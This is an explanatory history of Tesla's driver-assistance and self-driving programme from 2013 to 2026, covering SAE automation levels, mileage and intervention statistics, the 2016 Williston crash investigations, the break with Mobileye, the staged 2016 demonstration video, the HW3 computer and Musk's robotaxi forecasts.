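# Tesla's self-driving programme: its technology, its rivals and its forecasts, 2013–2026

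## What counts as a self-driving car

Tesla, the American electric-car maker led by Elon Musk, sells private customers a driving system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and navigates on most roads while a human driver watches and stands ready to take over. Tesla also runs a ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, which competes with Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. As of December 2026, private Teslas still need a driver to supervise them. Some of Tesla's taxis, and Waymo's, carry passengers without anyone on board responsible for supervising the driving, and Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.

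People call both a private Tesla and a Tesla taxi self-driving, and the two may even run the same software, but they differ in who has to notice and act when the software gets something wrong. When FSD version 15 reached its first American customers in November 2026, Musk said that the Robotaxis run it too, but Schock (2026) pointed out in *FSD 15 ist da* that customers still had to drive. Tesla also warns owners in its notes, copied on the update tracker Teslascope, that FSD "does not make your vehicle autonomous".

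### The work in a left turn

When a car turns left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, at a green light with no green arrow, its driving system has four jobs. It has to perceive the scene, including the lane, the signal, an oncoming van and a pedestrian about to step off the far kerb. It has to predict what the van and the pedestrian will do over the next few seconds, for instance whether the van will slow down. It has to plan, by choosing a gap and a path through it or deciding to wait. Then it has to control the steering, motor and brakes so that the car follows the path. Mistakes in one job carry into the next, so if the system fails to detect a motorcycle behind the van, it may plan a smooth turn into the motorcycle's lane.

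Self-driving cars can use three main kinds of sensor to perceive their surroundings. Cameras capture colours, lane paint, signs and signals, but software has to work out distances from the images. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure how far away objects are and how fast they are approaching. It works in fog and darkness, but its picture is coarse. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure distances and build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo uses all three, and the dispute over which sensors to use goes back years.

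### Who does the work: the SAE levels

Engineers and regulators usually describe how a person and a machine share the driving in terms from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The standard defines six levels of driving automation. It avoids the word "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars whose occupant does none of the driving, and cars in which a system does any part of it.

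At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 1 a system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both while the human watches the road and supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over at its request. A Level 4 system drives and also copes with its own failures, within set limits of place and conditions. Level 5 removes the limits. For the left turn, the levels that matter most to Tesla's story divide the work like this:

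| Moment in the turn | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Making sure the gap is safe | Driver, even if the system starts to move | System | System |
| A cyclist appears halfway across | Driver, if the system does not brake | System | System |
| A sensor or computer fails | Driver takes over | System brings the car to a safe stop | System brings the car to a safe stop |
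| The junction is outside the system's limits | Driver has to know this | System does not drive there | No such limits |

FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. In the owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla makes the driver responsible for whether the car stops at an intersection or goes through, and warns owners never to depend on the system for that. It also tells them, "You are driving Model Y at all times." A companion chapter, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, lists "unprotected turns with high-speed cross traffic" among the cases where a driver may have to step in. The car may well complete such a turn without a touch on the wheel, but the person in the seat is still the driver, even while looking at a phone, because SAE International assigns roles by how a system is meant to work, not by how people behave. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check for inattention,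 and a driver who ignores repeated warnings loses the system for the rest of the trip.

At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may sleep. The system must be able to reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. If a computer fails halfway through a turn, a backup might take over, clear the junction, park at the roadside and switch on the hazard lights. Some Level 4 systems prompt a person to drive, for example when a motorway ends. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, separates prompts that a person must answer to stay safe, as at Level 3, from prompts that a person must answer to reach the destination, as at Level 4. If no one answers a Level 4 prompt, the car parks before it reaches the destination.

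A Level 5 car could turn at any junction in its region of the world where a typically skilled human driver could, including an unfamiliar country crossroads with snow covering the lane lines. SAE International still allows it to pull over and wait out a flood or a white-out blizzard.

Nobody can establish a level by watching a car drive. SAE International treats levels as something the manufacturer assigns, as a statement of design intent, since no practical set of tests could settle the matter. It follows that a system meant for Level 4 remains a Level 4 system while a test driver sits behind the wheel, and that a Level 2 system does not rise to Level 4 by driving well. It also explains how Tesla could put the same software in a taxi and in a private car and have different levels apply, since the level describes the feature in use and not the vehicle or the code. The distinction has practical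 consequences. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, questioned Tesla about a function that it feared would lead drowsy drivers to use FSD and would imply a higher level than 2. (The levels allocate technical roles only. Legal liability for a crash is a separate matter.)

### Boundaries and human helpers

A Level 4 system is limited to its operating domain, which is the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather engineers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. A geofence is the domain's mapped geographical boundary, and the driverless service does not operate outside it. In July 2026 Tesla's geofences in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando included quieter neighbourhoods away from the city centres, according to a Reuters report that CTV News carried.

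"Level 4" means little unless the domain is specified. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades, and SAE International points out that they were much easier to build than a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather. Level 2 systems also have domains, but their makers need not enforce them. A Level 4 system must not start outside its domain, whereas the driver of a Level 2 system is expected to know when the system cannot handle the conditions.

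A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still rely on people. Companies often begin with a safety monitor, an employee who rides in the car and can stop it or take over. After removing the monitor, they may keep staff elsewhere for remote assistance. SAE International defines this as giving the car information or advice while it continues to do all the driving. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, an assistant might look through its cameras, see an empty bag and tell it to proceed. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time. Companies and journalists do not always distinguish between the two, but under SAE's definitions, a service that sometimes needs a remote human to take over the driving after a failure is Level 3, even if nobody is in the car.

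An intervention is a moment when a human takes over from the system; regulators tend to call it a "disengagement". In a private Tesla, the driver intervenes by braking, steering or pressing a control on the wheel. Many interventions have nothing to do with danger. In *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Nedelea described a reviewer who had to switch to manual driving because the car would not accept his choice of parking space. Developers therefore prefer to count "critical" interventions, those needed for safety, but someone must then judge what would have happened without the intervention.

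### What a mile counts

Companies often report progress in miles, which can mean at least four kinds of mile. A supervised mile is one that an owner drives with FSD engaged, ready to correct it. On a mile with a monitor, a company employee is there to correct the system instead. A driverless mile has nobody in the car to correct the system, and only these miles test whether it can cope alone. A paid mile is one for which a customer bought a ride. Paid miles measure the amount of business, may involve any amount of human supervision, and exclude the distance a taxi drives empty between fares.

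Tesla's robotaxi mileage includes rides with a safety monitor in the car. When it reported its second-quarter results on 22 July 2026, the company said that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis, including 380,000 miles without a monitor, according to CTV News. By subtraction, about 2.1 million of those miles, or 85%, had a Tesla employee on board. Many were in California, where every Robotaxi ride included one, according to Electrek. The subtraction assumes that customers paid for all 380,000 unsupervised miles. Smart Cities Dive quoted Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, as saying that the company had driven "more than 380,000 miles of unsupervised robotaxis", but he did not say there that a customer had paid for each of them.

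The comparison with rivals depends heavily on which Tesla total is used. Waymo had reported 220 million miles without a driver at the wheel by March 2026. That is 88 times Tesla's paid total from July and nearly 580 times its driverless total. Only the driverless total is directly comparable with Waymo's figure.

The definition also changes the apparent rate of growth. Tesla announced a million unsupervised miles in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether these included supervised rides or testing from before the service opened. If all 10 million were driverless, the total had grown about 26-fold since July. If they include rides with a monitor, the comparable July figure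 is at least 2.5 million, and the total grew at most fourfold.

### From one failure in a thousand miles to one in a million

Suppose a person drives 12,000 miles a year in ten-mile trips, and the car's system makes a serious mistake, one that a human would need to catch, once every 1,000 miles. Ninety-nine trips in a hundred go well, so the owner will understandably tell friends that the car drives itself. But the system still makes 12 serious mistakes a year. A watching driver has to brake or grab the wheel each time. Without one, the car turns across a van's path or does something comparable about once a month, and safety depends on luck and the other driver's reflexes.

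A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect to wait about 83 years for the first failure if the car failed once in 1,000,000 miles. A company with 1,000 cars, each driving the same distance, would expect 12 failures a year at that rate, and 12,000 a year if the cars failed once in 1,000 miles.

Owners cannot easily tell from everyday driving whether a car still needs a human driver. If failures occur at random and a car averages one every 1,000 miles, its owner has a 37% chance of driving the next 1,000 miles without seeing one. A month without failures, or a video of an hour without them, is therefore weak evidence that the car can operate without a driver. Proving that failures are very rare takes far more driving than any one person does.

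Real figures for FSD have improved greatly on this scale, though they count critical interventions rather than failures. In January 2025 Musk praised data pooled by drivers that showed version 13.2 travelling 724 highway miles per critical intervention, up from 85 on earlier versions, and called the improvement exponential (Fortune, 2025). The 12,000-mile driver would still have had to intervene about 17 times a year. Tesla claimed a further 25-fold improvement with version 15 in November 2026, but Nedelea noted that the company gave no starting figure, so the claim alone is not enough to calculate a rate. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, cited Electrek's estimate of roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions. If that is about right, the driver would intervene about once every four years, and the 1,000-car fleet would need 240 interventions a year.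 The estimate is rough, and the underlying counts depend on drivers, who sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss harmless errors.

A driverless system also needs more than a low error rate, because it has to detect trouble and respond safely. A taxi that got into difficulty every 1,000 miles but always detected the trouble and pulled over would be a nuisance but might be quite safe, while one that erred every 50,000 miles without detecting it could kill someone. A taxi operator can improve both the error rate and the response by choosing easier streets, keeping to good weather and having staff on call. A company that sells a car to drive almost anywhere can't do any of these things. That is probably a large part of why Tesla could remove the human from some taxis in Texas and Florida while its private customers, using what Musk describes as the same software, still had to watch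 the road.

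## Google and Tesla choose different routes, 2009–2016

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its engineers did not at first plan to remove the driver. By autumn 2012 they thought their software was good enough for people outside the team to try. They lent Lexus cars to Google employees who volunteered to use them for the motorway part of their commutes. The company gave its own account in *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), before the project took the name Waymo.

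Each volunteer drove to the motorway, merged, settled into a single lane and switched the system on. The volunteer then only had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A system that needs this supervision would now be classed as Level 2. The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew they were on camera.

The volunteers liked the system, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they broke their promise to watch the road. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google concluded that people trust such a system very quickly once they see it work. If so, improving the system can make drivers less reliable as a backup.

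Google's engineers considered ways to keep drivers alert, a challenge the industry calls the handoff problem. Google cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 1,600 feet in 17 seconds. A driver who has just looked up may not know what the traffic is doing. Google chose to build cars that would need no driver, partly because such cars could carry people who cannot drive.

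Google did not say how many volunteers or lapses there were, and it published the account in the same month that Tesla released Autopilot. The account is better evidence of why Google changed course than of how often drivers stop watching the road.

By mid-2015 Google had a small prototype designed without a steering wheel or pedals and hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020, according to Fortune (2015). In its monthly report for January 2016, Google (2016) said that it had 33 prototypes and 22 Lexus cars on public streets and had driven 1,419,672 miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Test drivers were on board for those miles, and Waymo took years more to remove them.

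### Tesla starts with the easy miles

Elon Musk began with a more modest aim. In September 2013 he told the Financial Times, "We should be able to do 90 percent of miles driven ..." (quoted in Ackerman, *Tesla Working Towards 90 Percent Autonomous Car Within Three Years*). He thought full autonomy was "a bridge too far" because the last few percent were incredibly hard. A year later he said a Tesla would probably be "90-percent capable of autopilot" in 2015, certainly on highways.

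This plan let Tesla sell a car that did the easy driving and left the rest to the driver. Google had tried much the same arrangement with its employees. In *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How*, Ackerman asked what the car would do in a situation it couldn't handle if the driver had fallen asleep. He also pointed out that "90 percent" could mean most of the driving on any road, or all of it on highways and less elsewhere.

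In October 2014, Tesla announced the first Autopilot hardware, which it was already fitting to every new Model S. The car had one forward-looking camera, a forward radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors that detected objects within about 16 feet. An EyeQ3 vision chip processed the camera's images. The chip came from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplied collision-detection systems to most of the car industry. Musk had described the project in 2013 as internal development, but Mobileye supplied the part that recognised lanes and vehicles.

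### How the first Autopilot drove

The software that used this hardware to steer, version 7.0, arrived a year later. Tesla sent it over the air to as many as 60,000 Model S owners on 14 October 2015, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015). The detailed descriptions of how it worked come from two federal investigations of a later crash, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) and the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

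Suppose a driver on a motorway sets a cruising speed of 70 miles an hour. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's adaptive cruise system, uses the camera and radar to check for a vehicle ahead in the same lane. If the lane is clear, it holds 70. If it detects a truck doing 60, it slows the Tesla to 60 and follows at a time gap the driver has selected. At 60 miles an hour, a two-second gap is 176 feet. When the truck leaves the lane, the Tesla accelerates back to 70.

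Once cruise control was on and the system could detect lane markings, the driver could add Autosteer. It used the painted lines and any vehicle directly in front to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver could tap the turn signal to make the car change lanes. Version 7.0 could also find a parking space and parallel park on command.

The system could not handle traffic crossing its path. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, and ruled out city streets, construction zones and places with cyclists or pedestrians. But the software did not enforce those limits, so a driver could switch Autosteer on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

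Tesla also checked for attention only indirectly, by measuring the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. In the version running by spring 2016, the first "Hold Steering Wheel" message appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds above 45 miles an hour. Below that speed, it appeared only if the road curved enough. If the driver ignored the message, a chime followed after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later. Five seconds after that, the car began to slow in its lane. Touching the wheel ended the sequence, even if the driver was not looking at the road.

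Owners soon posted videos of themselves driving hands-free, and Musk complained of people doing "crazy things", according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). Tesla modified the system in January 2016.

### "Complete autonomy in approximately two years"

By then Musk had set a more ambitious goal. In December 2015 he said that Tesla had all the pieces and needed only to refine them and make them work in a huge range of environments. "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years," he told Korosec (2015) in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. By complete autonomy he meant that a car could handle a whole trip with a lower chance of an accident than a human driver. He expected regulators to need at least another year, and five or more in some places. Fifteen months earlier he had said the technology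 was five or six years away.

In the same interview, Musk explained why such a forecast might fail. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month, and Musk was unimpressed. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he said. A car that stays in its lane on one stretch of motorway might fail on millions of other roads, in snow, rain or dust, and Musk spoke of "8 billion corner cases", or rare driving situations. He thought Hotz would need a company and several years of testing and bug-fixing to compete with Mobileye. But Tesla itself was selling a lane-keeping system for motorways at the time, and Musk expected to progress from that to self-driving on every road in only two years. Private Teslas still needed a supervising driver 11 years later.

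Musk and Google also disagreed over which cars to allow on the road. California's draft rules of December 2015 would have barred cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal, and Google objected. Musk agreed with the restriction for the time being, saying that the data did not yet support fully autonomous cars. He expected carmakers to collect the necessary data by running the software in "shadow mode", in which it records what it would have done while a human drives. Tesla later relied heavily on data from customers' cars to argue that it could develop driver assistance into autonomy.

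### The crash at Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S with Autopilot on, heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 miles an hour, where the limit was 65, and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him.

Neither the car nor Brown braked. The NTSB calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond, while NHTSA estimated at least seven. His last recorded action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, nearly two minutes before the impact. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The longest it went without detecting them was almost six minutes. It displayed seven warnings and sounded a first chime after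 six of them, but he always responded before the second chime. Investigators could not establish what he was doing instead of watching the road.

In a statement reproduced in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. NHTSA described a more basic limitation in the car's emergency braking, which generally required the camera and radar to agree on a threat. Mobileye's chip classified vehicles using images of their rears, so it did not treat the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The system might therefore have missed the trailer against a dark sky too.

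NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers and found that none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a target crossing its path.

In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect, but said this was not a finding that none existed. It judged that Tesla had considered inattentive drivers during development and had addressed the unreasonable risk from misuse. It also reported that the rate of crashes that set off airbags fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. That figure cannot show that Autopilot itself prevented the crashes, because it covers all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any miles before installation.

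The NTSB was more critical in September 2017. It said the probable cause included the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The agency recommended that makers of Level 2 systems restrict them to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention.

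The two agencies were partly answering different questions. NHTSA looked for a defect, and a system not designed to respond to crossing traffic is working as intended when it doesn't. The NTSB looked for causes, which could include the design. The agencies did disagree about Tesla's safeguards against inattention, and the finding that Brown's hands were detected on the wheel for only 25 seconds supports the NTSB's view. NTSB board member Christopher Hart added that very few owners read the manual, and that the road where Brown died was arguably a highway anyway.

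Tesla pointed out that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, against one per 94 million miles for all American vehicles. A single death is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely, and it could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. Tesla was also comparing a system meant for highways, with a human supervising, to every kind of vehicle and road. But its strategy did let it accumulate miles quickly. Less than nine months after its release, Autopilot had driven about 90 times as far as Google's software had by January 2016, although Tesla had to rely on customers to supervise it.

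In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before the first warning to two or three minutes at speeds above 45 miles an hour, and began locking out drivers who needed repeated warnings. Musk said this update, which also gave the radar a larger role, would probably have prevented Brown's death. A forthcoming European rule called for a warning after 15 seconds with hands off the wheel and a controlled shutdown after a minute. In March 2019 a newer Tesla using partial automation hit another truck crossing a Florida highway, at Delray Beach.

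### The break with Mobileye

Mobileye announced in July 2016 that it would not work with Tesla beyond the EyeQ3. Its chairman, Amnon Shashua, cited the company's reputation and the need for an extremely high level of safety. Musk blamed the work of supporting older carmakers' hundreds of models, which he said gave Mobileye "a very high engineering drag coefficient". A source inside Tesla said the company planned to replace Mobileye's camera software with its own (Korosec, 2016, *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*).

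The argument turned bitter in September, when Shashua told Reuters that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla replied that it had never described Autopilot as self-driving. Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016) reported that Tesla then accused Mobileye of trying to force it to abandon its own vision system, pay more and use Mobileye's products in future cars. Tesla said Mobileye withdrew support when Tesla refused, and only then cited safety.

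Mobileye answered that it knew little about Tesla's vision work except that a small team existed. It said it had raised concerns about hands-free driving in May 2015, that Musk had promised in person that Autopilot would be "hands on", and that Tesla had released a hands-free mode anyway. Reuters could not verify those exchanges, and Mobileye declined to provide more evidence, according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016).

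Tesla and Mobileye may each have been telling part of the truth. The NTSB's data confirm that Tesla shipped a system that allowed minutes of hands-free driving, whatever Musk had promised, and both companies acknowledged that Tesla was developing its own vision software. Without Mobileye, Tesla had to make that software do what the EyeQ3 had done. Musk wanted it to do much more, having said in his July statement that Tesla was "laser-focused on achieving full self-driving capability".

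## Hardware for full autonomy and a million promised robotaxis, 2016–2019

Three months later, on 19 October 2016, Tesla (2016) announced that every car it was building had the hardware to drive itself "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". Musk told reporters that the hardware was good enough for Level 5, according to The Drive.

Each car had eight cameras instead of one, which covered every direction at a range of up to 250 metres. It also had a forward radar, and 12 ultrasonic sensors with nearly twice the range of the earlier ones. Tesla said the new Nvidia computer was more than 40 times as powerful as its predecessor. It ran Tesla's own vision software, which replaced Mobileye's.

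At first the new cars could do less than the old ones. They went on sale without automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding or adaptive cruise control, which Tesla planned to switch on by software update after further calibration. In early 2017 Tesla released a version of Autopilot for them that used only one of their eight cameras. An update a month later added a second.

In 2016 nobody had yet built a Level 5 car, so Tesla could not have tested whether its sensors were enough for one, and its announcement was a forecast about software it had yet to write. Michael Harley, an analyst at the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book, said at the time that fitting Level 4 hardware to a new car was "actually not a challenge", because the hardware was essentially cameras, radars and processors.

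Tesla sold the software anyway, charging $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features due in 2017, and another $3,000 for Full Self-Driving Capability, according to Electrek. Customers could not try Tesla's system for city streets until 2020. Tesla also told owners that once their cars drove themselves, they could not use them to pick up Uber passengers and would have to join its own planned service, the Tesla Network, Fortune reported in 2016.

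### The 2016 video

Tesla promoted the new system with a video in which a Model X drives from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto with a man in the driver's seat. A caption says that he "is only there for legal reasons" and that the car is driving itself. Musk tweeted that the car had used "no human input at all" on city streets and a highway before finding a parking space.

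In mid-2022 Ashok Elluswamy, by then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained under oath how the Autopilot team had made the video. He was testifying in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2023), he said the team had used a 3D map of a route chosen in advance. Drivers took control during test runs, and when the team tried to show the car parking itself with no driver, the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park. A lawyer asked whether the video showed how Autopilot performed in production cars at the time, and Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the team meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could have in 2016.

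Musk had told the team something similar in private. In emails Bloomberg later saw, he wrote that "it is fine to hardcode some of it", meaning engineers could write instructions for that particular drive, because Tesla would supply production code later. According to Carscoops, he added that he would tell the world what the car would be able to do, not what it could do on delivery. But Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reported that he also dictated the opening text, which was in the present tense.

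The video is evidence that a car with the new sensors could complete one mapped route after failed attempts, but not of how it would do on a road the team had not prepared for. Musk had said "demoware is easy" ten months earlier, when he dismissed a rival's home-built car.

### Los Angeles to New York

When Musk announced the hardware, he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York and then park. Nobody would need to touch anything on the way, including the charger.

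In February 2018 Musk admitted that he had missed the deadline, telling analysts that Tesla had been concentrating on producing the Model 3. He said the company could have done the drive, but only with so much specialised code that the software would have worked on just that route, which was "not really a true solution" (Green Car Reports). He now expected the drive to happen in three to six months. By August he was saying that the Autopilot team would do better to work on safety and existing features, according to TechYes. Musk was right that a drive on hand-written code would have proved little, but he had accepted such a drive for the 2016 video.

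A Tesla did cover the route in January 2026, about eight years late. Alex Roy, an investor and long-distance driver, and two companions took his Model S 3,081 miles to New York in just over 58 hours, partly through snow. In *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026), Roy said the only disengagement came when he accidentally touched the wheel. A few weeks earlier, another owner, David Moss, had crossed from California to South Carolina without an intervention. Tesla publicised that trip in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026).

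These drives were impressive but supervised, and Roy's car had a computer two generations newer than the one Tesla announced in 2016. Roy's team had also been testing each new version of FSD against Musk's promise, so this drive was the success in a series of attempts. A system that needed human help about once every 3,000 miles would complete such a trip unaided more than a third of the time.

### Customers' cars, Tesla's chips

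Tesla sold the software early, so customers paid for the cameras and computers it needed for development. Those customers also drove the cars and supervised the system, while Google had to buy its test cars and employ people to sit in them.

The programme's leaders changed often. Sterling Anderson, who ran Autopilot when Tesla announced the hardware, left within a few months. Chris Lattner, a software engineer from Apple, replaced him and stayed for about six months. Jim Keller, a chip designer, then led the work until 2018. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, joined in 2017 and directed the neural-network work until 2022. Stuart Bowers was vice-president of engineering in 2019. Elluswamy was a software engineer on the Autopilot team when it recorded the video, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*. He now runs Tesla's AI software.

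Keller and Pete Bannon, another chip designer, started work on Tesla's own computer in February 2016, eight months before the company declared that its cars had all the hardware they needed. By the autumn of 2018, Karpathy was saying that Tesla had trained large networks that the computers in cars on the road were too slow to run. Tesla promised customers who had bought Full Self-Driving a free replacement computer, HW3, which later proved too weak for the newest software as well.

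### How Tesla collected its examples

In a talk to investors in April 2019, transcribed as *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, Karpathy explained the role of customers' cars. A neural network receives an image as a grid of brightness values and turns it into predictions, such as where the lane lines run. Before training, its connections have random strengths, so its predictions are useless. Engineers give it an image with the right answer, then adjust each connection slightly to make that answer more probable. They repeat this millions of times.

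The network learns whatever patterns fit its training examples. If those mostly show straight motorways, it may predict a straight lane on a curving residential street. To correct this, engineers have to find many images of curved streets, label the lanes correctly and train the network again, because they cannot instruct it to use the painted lines and ignore the trees. Tesla therefore needed pictures of unusual things more than extra hours of ordinary driving.

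One of Karpathy's examples was a car with a bicycle on a rack at the back. The network reported two objects, a car and a bicycle, so the planning software had to allow for a cyclist who was not there. Tesla fixed such errors in a loop:

1. **Trigger.** Software in the cars flags a possible mistake, for instance when the network is uncertain or the driver takes over. Engineers look through the results and find the bicycle problem.
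2. **Upload.** They use a few of the images to define a search, and send it to customers' cars. Cars that come across a similar scene send back pictures of it.
3. **Labelling.** Human annotators mark each car and its bicycle as a single car.
4. **Retraining.** Engineers add the new images to the training set and train the network again. They also keep examples of the original failure as a test for later versions.
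5. **Silent testing.** Tesla can run the new network in shadow mode before letting it control the car. Its mistakes become the triggers for another round.

Some triggers were indirect. Flickering in the boxes that the network drew around stop signs behind leaves helped Tesla's engineers realise that it had trouble with these signs. They trained a detector for partly hidden signs, sent it to the fleet and got back tens of thousands of examples, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*.

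Human labelling is slow and expensive, so Tesla looked for events that software could label using later footage. When another car moves into the Tesla's lane, software can go back to an earlier image and label that car as one that will cut in 1.3 seconds later. Tesla collected about half a million such images without human labelling and used them to train a network. In shadow mode, the network sometimes predicted a cut-in when a car had only drifted towards the line. Tesla fed these errors back into training and, after several rounds, let the network influence the driving. It similarly used drivers' steering to train a network to predict a path through a junction.

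Tesla selected very little of what its cars recorded for training, although Musk said at the event that everyone was "training the network all the time". For a new version in 2021, it used 221 kinds of trigger and seven rounds of shadow testing to collect a million ten-second videos, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. A million cars driving at once would record that much in ten seconds. The advantage of a large fleet was that some car would soon meet a rare situation, such as a truck carrying a truck carrying another truck, which Karpathy said he had not known was possible.

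Karpathy concluded that Tesla would improve faster than its competitors because its cars met rare situations more often. His examples make it plausible that the loop fixed particular errors, but he gave no before-and-after error rates. If the network confidently misses something and the driver doesn't react, there may be nothing to trigger an upload, and the loop would not correct the error.

### The HW3 computer

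Tesla presented all this on 22 April 2019 at Autonomy Day, an investor event that lasted nearly three hours (Reisinger, 2019, *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event*). The event began with HW3. Tesla engineers Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues described the chip more fully in their slides for a technical conference that summer.

In a typical vision network, 99.7% of the operations multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Tesla therefore gave each chip two accelerators that do little else. Each accelerator has a 96-by-96 grid of 9,216 units, and each unit can do two billion multiply-and-add steps a second. If the multiplication and the addition are counted separately, each accelerator can do almost 37 trillion operations a second. Each computer has two chips, and Tesla gave its total as 144 trillion operations a second.

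The engineers also designed the chip to process one image at a time. Data-centre computers often process images in batches for efficiency, but a moving car can't wait for a batch to fill. Each accelerator had 32 megabytes of fast memory beside it, so it rarely had to fetch data from slower chips. The two chips had separate power supplies, and Musk said the car could keep driving if either one failed. The computer cost Tesla 20% less than the old one. It fitted the same connectors, so mechanics could install it in cars built from 2016 onwards.

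Tesla measured the new computer at 2,300 images a second, 21 times as many as the Nvidia system it replaced. Tesla also compared the computer, whose two chips could together do 144 trillion operations a second, with a single Nvidia chip intended for driver assistance. In *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, Nvidia objected that Tesla should have used Nvidia's own Pegasus computer, which could do 320 trillion, and that Tesla had also understated the single chip's speed. Neither company's figures measure how well a car drives. A faster computer can run a larger network, but Tesla still had to train one that was reliable enough.

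### A million robotaxis

According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), Musk expected the software to be "feature complete" by the end of 2019. He expected Tesla to be confident by the second quarter of 2020 that people in the car did not need to pay attention, and to have regulators' approval in at least some places by the end of that year. "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road," he said, according to The Drive. Tesla would convert the cars with a software update.

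Musk allowed about six months between the first two dates for Tesla to get from a feature-complete car to one that nobody had to watch. Most of the difficulty was in that step, because a feature-complete car can attempt every kind of driving but may still make a serious mistake every few hundred miles. His figure of a million was an estimate of how many Teslas would have the right hardware within a year, which depended mainly on car production. To turn them into taxis, Tesla would also have needed the software, regulatory approval and a great many willing owners.

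Tesla planned a business that combined features of Uber and Airbnb. Owners could add their cars to the Tesla Network when they were not using them, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30% of the revenue. It would supply its own cars where there were too few. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reported that Tesla estimated a gross profit of $30,000 a year for each car. Tesla also said that a Model 3 robotaxi cost less than $38,000. It was designing cars to last a million miles, although its batteries at the time would last only 300,000 to 500,000.

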